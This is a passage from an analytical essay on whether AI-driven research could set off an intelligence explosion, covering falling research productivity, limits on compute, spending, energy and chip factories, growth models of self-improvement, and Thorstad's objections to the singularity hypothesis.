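Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research behind this growth in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers consistently, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

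The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but sustaining that growth took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) reports that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, has fallen in both agriculture and medicine. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising by roughly 1.5 percent a year, while research on those crops increased several times over. In medicine, research productivity fell whether progress was measured by the number of new drugs or by the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s but productivity growth is no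 faster, and research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

Output can still grow exponentially under these conditions, because its growth rate depends on research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If productivity halves while the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate stays the same. Moore's law could therefore appear as steady exponential progress on a chart of chips while the research effort needed to sustain it rose steeply.

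This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's law. Kurzweil counts rising spending as an extra force that accelerates exponential growth, but in these cases spending had to rise just to keep growth constant. Spending cannot rise faster than the economy forever, because a country eventually runs out of workers to move into research.

Bloom and his colleagues measure progress in percentages, which suits an exponential trend because such a trend needs constant percentage growth. The percentage contributed by each researcher has fallen, though each may be adding more transistors than ever, since a 10 percent improvement to a modern chip adds vastly more transistors than a 10 percent improvement to a chip from 1971. Roodman gives a better reason to think growth could still accelerate. Even if each improvement costs more, a larger economy can afford more research, and its growth can accelerate if its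 resources increase fast enough to outweigh the extra difficulty.

### Replacing the missing researchers

Advocates argue that AI could make this happen by restoring the loop that falling birth rates broke. A richer society can build more computers even if it chooses not to have more children. If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, extra output can again fund more research, which produces ideas that raise output further. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that even if ideas become harder to find, growth can still accelerate when more output leads to a larger human population. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

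The restored loop could also run much faster than the old one. At its peak growth rate of 2.1 percent a year, the human population would have needed about 33 years to double, and children take many years to become scientists. But anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system almost immediately.

But the long acceleration in Kremer's data happened while people did all the research. It is evidence about progress driven by machines only if machines can replace human researchers almost completely. The machines would also have to multiply fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would grow faster as quicker discovery used up the easier ideas sooner. If technology advanced at twice its past pace, research productivity might halve every six or seven years instead of every 13.

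## Can computing power keep growing fast?

AI systems can replace human researchers in large numbers only if there are enough chips to run them on. People often use "Moore's law" loosely to cover three different quantities: how many transistors fit on a chip, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much computing power the world has in total. Total computing power has grown much faster than the other two because companies have spent far more on chips each year. Its growth could therefore slow sharply even if chips keep improving.

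### Density, price and total compute

Strictly speaking, Moore's law is about how densely transistors are packed on a chip. The P100, an AI processor that Nvidia launched in 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The processor in Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has 208 billion on two pieces of about 800 square millimetres each. Density rose about fivefold in those nine years, or roughly 20 percent a year. Bloom and his colleagues found a faster rate of 35 percent a year up to 2014, but sustaining it already took ever more research effort.

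Computation per dollar has grown faster. The research group Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Most of the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures use the makers' specifications, and chips often perform below those specifications in real use.

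Denser chips explain only part of this gain. The GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors as the P100 but does about 200 times as much work, because Nvidia has devoted more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI needs. It costs about 5.5 times as much, so it does about 37 times as much work per dollar.

Kurzweil's figure of 50 percent for how much cheaper information technology becomes every year is too high for AI chips. At Epoch AI's rate, a given amount of computation becomes about a third cheaper each year. After ten years, computation that originally cost $1,000 would cost about $19, compared with about $1 at Kurzweil's rate.

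Total compute is harder to count, because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the number of simple operations it can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that companies had bought the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by early 2026.

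| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density of Nvidia's AI chips, 2016–2025 | 1.2-fold | 3.8 years |
| Computation per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

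The often-quoted doubling time of seven months comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of the total stock of computing power. That estimate covers 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips and quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported in November 2026 that growth has been slower since then. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. This is very fast exponential growth, but it has not been accelerating.

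Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips because developers have used more chips at once and trained for longer. This cannot continue indefinitely. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's total AI compute grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the total doubles every year. Starting from 5 percent, that share would reach 100 percent in a little over four years.

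Counting operations per second may also understate recent progress. Running a large model depends heavily on how quickly chips fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which takes these speeds into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

### How long can spending grow?

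If the compute sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, spending must be growing by roughly 70 percent a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7), which accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in compute. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price data rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

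Chips can in principle keep getting better for decades, but a rough calculation shows that the size of the economy would limit spending much sooner. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the market researcher TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies in the United States and China, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, to make about $957 billion in capital investments in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025. It expects a further 60 percent increase in 2027. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126 trillion in 2026 and $158 trillion in 2031. The table extends both trends, with spending growing by 60 percent a year.

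| Year | Nine companies' investment | World output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.96 trillion | $126 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | $132 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2029 | $3.9 trillion | $145 trillion | 2.7% |
| 2031 | $10 trillion | $158 trillion | 6.3% |
| 2033 | $26 trillion | $174 trillion | 15% |
| 2035 | $66 trillion | $190 trillion | 35% |

Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, makes up about a quarter of world output. By 2035 these nine companies would have to invest more than the whole world normally does. If their spending kept doubling every year, as it did in 2026, it would pass 10 percent of world output as early as 2030.

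The starting figure is imprecise because it covers all capital spending by these companies, including Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other builders of AI data centres. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (May 2026) attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to higher component prices. But because spending grows so quickly in this example, halving the starting figure would delay each date by less than two years.

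Companies may run short of cash well before the size of the world economy limits their spending. Epoch AI compared investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their cash from operations. Investment was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash from operations by about 23 percent. At those rates, investment would exceed cash from operations in about the third quarter of 2026.

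The results for that quarter came close to this forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 84 percent more than a year earlier. All except Microsoft spent more cash than they took in. Investors reacted badly to some of the results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the worst trading day in its history even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

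The companies can still borrow or sell shares. They also remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its working life. Microsoft said demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply. But lenders and shareholders will fund growth of 70 percent a year only if they expect AI to earn the money back.

The table assumes that the world economy grows at an ordinary pace. Advocates can reasonably reply that if AI made output grow much faster, spending on chips could rise without taking a larger share of output. But this makes the argument partly circular, because computing power has to keep growing to produce the AI that raises output, and output has to rise to pay for the computing power.

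### Electricity, factories and memory

Chips also need power. The AI chips in use by early 2026 could draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and data centres need roughly twice as much as their chips because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. By July 2026, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. TrendForce expects data centres of all kinds to reach a capacity of about 155 gigawatts in 2026, up 29 percent (release reposted on ohsem.me, 2026).

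That increase is about 35 gigawatts, which fits the spending figures. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, so $957 billion would pay for 32 to 38 gigawatts. In the example above, spending would reach $16 trillion in 2032. At the same cost per gigawatt, companies would add more than 500 gigawatts that year, which is more than the average electricity use of the entire United States.

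Larger projects take longer to build. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the delay between deciding to invest and having working compute at different scales.

| Investment by one AI company | What it requires | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
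| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Longer delays slow growth because investors usually want to see whether the last project paid off before they fund a much larger one. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar system would arrive in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push it back to about 2035.

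The analysis predicted that growth would probably slow soon, but so far investors have been bolder than it assumed, and spending roughly doubled in the following year. Companies can also shorten the delays. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the typical one to two years. But Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

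Chip factories could be the longest-lasting limit on growth. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Epoch AI estimates a wait of 12 to 18 months for advanced chip-making equipment, most of which comes from ASML. A manufacturer then has to install the equipment and learn to produce chips with few defects.

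A finished AI chip also needs fast memory stacked beside the processor and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, rather than the supply of processors, limited AI chip output in 2025. When manufacturers expand one of these stages, another can become the bottleneck.

Memory has already become much more expensive. In April 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the price of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, would rise by 125 percent during the year and that a shortage of storage would last into 2027. Phone and computer makers also need DRAM, so rapid growth in AI raises their costs.

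AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing factory capacity, but only until they have taken most of it. In August, Gartner (2026) expected AI data centres to account for 36.5 percent of the world's chip revenue in 2026 and 53 percent in 2030. That shift alone would increase AI's chip supply by less than 50 percent over four years. Most further growth has to come from new factories or better chips.

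Local opposition adds to the delays. Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use and pollution from on-site generators, and because they fear higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes in the United States, found that by March 2025 opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. A developer that loses one site can often build elsewhere, so local campaigns are more likely to slow growth than stop it, unless whole states or countries restrict construction.

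### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Even unlimited money and factories would leave physical limits. The best known is Landauer's bound, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. If a computer erases it by setting it to 0, only one state remains, so the bit has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics says that total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by at least as much, and they do so by absorbing heat. The minimum heat is

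*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, *kT* ln 2 is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations per second, so each operation uses about 3.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules. That is about 15 million times the minimum energy needed to erase eight bits, which might be all that an ideal circuit erases per operation. Ordinary circuits erase more bits because they erase information at every step of a calculation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the H100 uses about 120,000 times the minimum.

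Conventional chips cannot reach the bound, because heat makes atoms and electrons jostle at random. This jostling flips a switch with a probability of roughly e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *E* is now the energy that holds the switch in place. At Landauer's bound the probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. A chip with 80 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second performs about 10<sup>25</sup> switching operations a day. To keep errors to about one a day, each operation needs about 80 times Landauer's minimum energy. That reduces the room for improvement from a factor of 120,000 to about 1,500.

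The GB300 does 200 times as much work as the P100 but draws nearly five times as much power, so the work done per joule has risen about 40-fold since 2016, or about 50% a year. At that rate, a 1,500-fold improvement would take about 18 years, so conventional chips would reach the limit in about 2040, counting from the H100's launch in 2022. Progress could slow earlier because part of the recent gain came from shortening the numbers used in calculations from 16 bits to 4, which leaves little room to shorten them further. Moving data along wires also takes energy, no matter how efficient the switches are.

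Cooling the chips does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the energy saved to pump the heat out to its warmer surroundings.

### Ways around the limits

Kurzweil's answer to such limits is a new paradigm, and reversible computers are the most radical candidate. They keep enough information to run every step backwards, so they erase almost nothing and Landauer's bound hardly applies to them. Researchers are also trying to compute with light, or inside memory so that data travels less. None of these approaches has yet replaced ordinary chips in AI data centres, and a replacement would need its own factories.

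More specialized chips could come sooner. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e, a chip made only for AI, delivers about 2.6 times as much computation per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025. Part of the difference is that Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay a large profit margin. Removing that margin would be a one-time reduction in the price of computation.

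AI can also help design chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists improvements to production chip circuits among AI's achievements so far. Better designs could keep computation per dollar rising after transistors stop shrinking. Faster design does less to increase the total supply of computing power, because the chips still have to be made in factories that may take years to build.

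The strongest reply is that software also improves. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds, and better hardware cuts the price of that compute by about a third. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, the cost of a given AI task would therefore fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

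This is good evidence that today's AI will become cheap, which would be valuable in itself. It is weaker evidence that AI will keep becoming more capable, since more advanced systems may need much more compute. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that past progress in algorithms came while compute was growing rapidly, so nobody knows how well it would continue without that growth.

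### After 2030

Computing power looks set to keep growing fast until about 2028. Amazon and Google both plan to invest more in 2027 than in 2026, and Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028. Epoch AI's dashboard describes current trends as likely to last through 2030, but by then, growth at the present rate would depend heavily on outside investors.

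In the 2030s, fast growth in computing power depends on AI earning enough to pay for its own expansion. If spending grew only as fast as the big companies' cash, at 23 percent a year, new computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at their recent pace, new computing power would grow 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 21 months. Chips might then improve more slowly, because manufacturers pay for research out of their sales.

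Growth of 1.5-fold a year is still exponential, so it would satisfy the weaker form of the premise. But over ten years it would multiply the computing power sold each year by about 50, compared with nearly 10,000 at today's growth rate.

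## When does self-improvement run away?

Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long it would take to build.

Chalmers fills part of the gap with a premise he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such generations, intelligence would be more than 100 times its starting level. The thesis therefore only has to hold until machines are, in Chalmers's comparison, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

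If the thesis fails, machine intelligence can level off. Chalmers considers gains that start at 10 percent and halve each time, which would leave machines only about 21 percent more intelligent than people. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process, but he still finds the thesis plausible. As evidence, he argues that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

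The thesis is about generations of machines, not years. If each generation takes a year and adds 10 percent, intelligence grows exponentially at a constant 10 percent a year. For the growth rate to rise, later generations must either bring larger percentage gains or arrive at shorter intervals. Chalmers expects shorter intervals, because the machines would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

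### The threshold

One equation can describe slowing, steady and explosive improvement. Let *A* be some measure of an AI system's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

The constant *k* sets the starting speed. The exponent *p* is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to ability. If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. The proportionality thesis requires *p* to be at least 1. If *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the system improves. If *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's equation for world output has the same form.

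The table starts each case at *A* = 1, with *k* at 0.5 a year.

| Years elapsed | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The three cases look almost the same after one year. When *p* is 1.5, the first doubling takes 14 months, the second 10 and the third 7. Infinitely many more fit into the next 17 months.

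Values of *p* closer to 1 are much harder to tell apart. After three years, *A* is about 4.0 if *p* is 0.9 and about 5.1 if *p* is 1.1. At 1.1, *A* becomes infinite in year 20. At 0.9, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but *A* still reaches 1,024 times its starting level by then. Self-improvement that never runs away could therefore still change the world, and rough measurements over a few years might not show whether it will run away.

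### When ideas get harder to find

To estimate *p*, economists need a theory of how research produces progress. Most recent models of self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each one. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

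(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>

If the number of researchers stays fixed and *β* is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology improves. Human researchers can keep it steady only if their numbers keep rising, which is the pattern Bloom and his colleagues found in computer chips.

AI changes the equation because better technology can supply more researchers. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of compute can supply. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, or *L* = *CA*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

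d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

If compute is fixed, this is the earlier equation with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if the returns ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

Suppose efficiency has doubled ten times, so that the same computers supply 1,024 times as much research labour. If *λ* is 0.5, duplicated effort reduces this to 32 times as much useful research. If *β* is 0.4, each further 1% gain in efficiency takes 16 times as much research as at the start, but progress is still twice as fast. If *β* is 0.6, each gain takes 64 times as much research, and progress is half as fast.

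The returns ratio is easier to estimate than *λ* or *β* separately. When research effort grows steadily, the ratio equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1.

Papers use the letter *r* for different things. Ord uses it for the exponent *p*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the ratio *λ*/*β*, as do Eth and Davidson (2025) in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, the exponent is 1.25 but the ratio is 2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their other values are not comparable.

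Replacing *L* with *CA* also assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI system is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), which defends the idea of an explosion, objected that people bring different training and ideas to a team, whereas copies of one system are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a company that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. He argued that the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, and that outside recruits would on average be less able than Ava. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. If so, *λ* would be lower for AI systems than for people, and acceleration would be less likely. Training several different systems would reduce the problem but take more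 compute.

### Acceleration without a singularity

In these equations, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If the pace of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*, then *A* grows double exponentially, as in Kurzweil's law, and always stays finite. For example, an ability that starts at 10 and squares every year would rise to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil considered this form more plausible than one that led to infinity.

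This form of growth requires an unusually precise relationship between ability and progress. Ord's more general reason for doubting that self-improvement would lead to a singularity is that every feedback loop takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the noise builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI, each step includes designing, training and testing a new system, which can take months. Ord calls the time for one loop the "generation time".

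If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so ability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. It can still grow very quickly. If each generation takes three months and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on, ability would grow 1,024-fold in the first year and about 69-billion-fold in two years.

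A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If generations take 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. At that rate, 83 generations would take five years and about 12,400 would take ten.

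A singularity can also be much less dramatic than growth without one. In one of Ord's examples, generation times shrink slightly too slowly for a singularity, but each generation multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. Starting from 1, *A* would have more than 600 digits after four generations. In another, generation times shrink just fast enough, but *A* gains only 1, then a half, then a third, and so on. It would eventually reach infinity, but after a thousand generations it would have gained only about 7.5. The prospect of abundance depends on how far machines improve within a few decades, and we can't tell that from the presence of a singularity in the model.

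Solomonoff's example of AI systems that design faster processors shows how much the generation time matters. In his version, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this with a case in which no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
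|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The minimum makes no difference until three months before the singularity would have happened. From then on, speed grows exponentially, though still by a factor of 16 each year. With a one-year minimum, speed would only double each year, reaching 8 after four years and 32 after six.

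Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to follow a similar course. Progress would start at the pace of human researchers and accelerate while automation shortened the generation time. It would then continue exponentially at machine speed before leveling off.

Nobody knows how short the generation time could become. Ord notes that improving the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving its main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so they could become progressively faster. Ord accepts that these times could fall far but thinks each would eventually reach a minimum. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent could rewrite its own tools every few seconds, but it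 would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same.

### Where improvement could stop

Ability may also have a ceiling. The simplest way to model one is to add a term that slows growth more as ability increases, which turns exponential growth into an S-shaped curve. Super-exponential growth can level off in the same way.

Ord describes several kinds of ceiling on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic event. More intelligence might require more energy and matter than the solar system can supply. Long before that, silicon chips could reach their limits, or neural networks could turn out to be much worse than the best possible algorithms. Training data could leave out skills that people find hard to put into words. The first self-improving system might also have a weakness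 that it could not overcome.

These ceilings could be far apart. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently produced the most intelligent beings possible, so there is probably room above the human level. But that does not show that today's methods can get there. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the distance to the limits of software as one of its model's four main parameters. If software could become only ten times more efficient, the explosion would end after just over three doublings, even with a returns ratio above 1.

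People could also deliberately stop the self-improvement, or the machines could choose not to build successors. Chalmers considers the most likely obstacle to be a lack of motivation or active prevention.

The possibility of a ceiling limits what early measurements can show. Ord points out that whether growth leads to a singularity depends on returns at every future level of ability, including levels no system has reached. Suppose an AI system's ability rose by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the third. This would be good evidence of acceleration, but the pattern could stop the following month or continue forever without leading to a singularity.

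### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to advocates' further claim that machine intelligence will keep growing exponentially or faster until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

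Thorstad says even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Some advocates assume far faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad replies that rapid growth often slows, as population growth did.

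He also argues that ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity could compound into a very large one over many rounds of improvement.

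Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers make nine tenths of a calculation instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the calculation runs only ten times as fast. He adds that better chips require mines, factories and power plants, and that the laws of physics eventually stop any line of improvement.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's use of Turing. One example from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high through a hundred generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. Both criticisms are convincing, and without the Turing example Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis.

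Better evidence would come from the history of research, but Bostrom misreads it. In *Summary*, a short version of the paper, Thorstad and Harris (2024) report his claim that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Research effort on chips actually rose 18-fold. Constant effort would make *β* zero, and any amount of useful AI labour would then make *p* greater than 1. Because effort rose, *β* is above zero, and the history does not show whether *λ* is larger than *β*.

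### Replies from growth models

In the comments on the summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied that growth models can produce hyperbolic growth even when returns to research diminish strongly, provided that AI can replace most human labour and extra output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never considered diminishing returns decisive, because advocates can always assume faster growth elsewhere to make up for them. He was asking for a strong argument that the assumptions are true.

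Sevilla is right that an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's point that small declines add up is incomplete, because the supply of AI researchers can also grow in every round. In the earlier example, research became 16 times as hard while progress doubled in speed. But a model that allows acceleration is not evidence that acceleration will happen, so Thorstad's demand for measurements of the real values is reasonable.

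Other commenters challenged the bottleneck objection. One argued that intelligent systems find ways around bottlenecks, and that the objection would wrongly have ruled out superhuman performance at chess and Go. Another pointed out that AI developers can often substitute one input for another, such as by using compute to generate more training data. These examples show that some bottlenecks can be overcome, but not that AI can get round all of them quickly, especially those that involve factories or slow experiments.

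The commenters also disagreed about what counts as a singularity. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a period in which the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26 percent a year. This is much weaker than the hypothesis Thorstad criticises, since it does not require machines far more intelligent than people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend both a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, and say that the objections to the weak version are much less compelling. Abundance does not obviously require the strong version, since a very large supply of research labour at roughly human level might be enough.

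### Linear on what scale?

Thorstad's last objection is that huge improvements in hardware have brought only modest improvements in performance. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. If linear progress requires exponential growth in hardware, exponential progress would require even faster growth.

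Ord replies that whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players and computer programs. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour, and an 800-point lead means about 100 to 1. Suppose a program gains 400 points every ten years. Its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade.

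Changing the scale can weaken the case for an explosion just as easily. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that his argument can succeed on one measure and fail on another. He asks for a measure that fits people's intuitive idea of intelligence, but people cannot tell by intuition whether a player rated 2,800 is twice as good as one rated 1,400 or thousands of times better.

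However, a logarithmic scale cannot remove a singularity. When *p* is 1.5, *A* has doubled four times after three years and six times after three and a half. The number of doublings is a logarithmic measure of ability, and it also reaches infinity after four years.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure how much each improvement speeds up the next, since that is the effect that matters for the feedback loop. The results from chess and weather prediction show what computing power did for performance on particular tasks, not whether better AI researchers improve AI faster than the work becomes harder. They still give us reason not to assume that a thousand times as much compute will produce a system a thousand times as capable. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in compute, adjusted for better software, could bring linear or exponential growth in capabilities, or something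 in between.

### Efficiency and intelligence

The runaway condition *λ* > *β* applies to efficiency, because *A* measures how much research labour a computer can supply. Suppose an AI system can do the work of a competent researcher and its software becomes 1,000 times more efficient. The same computers could run 1,000 copies instead of one, but every copy might have the same abilities as the original. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion".

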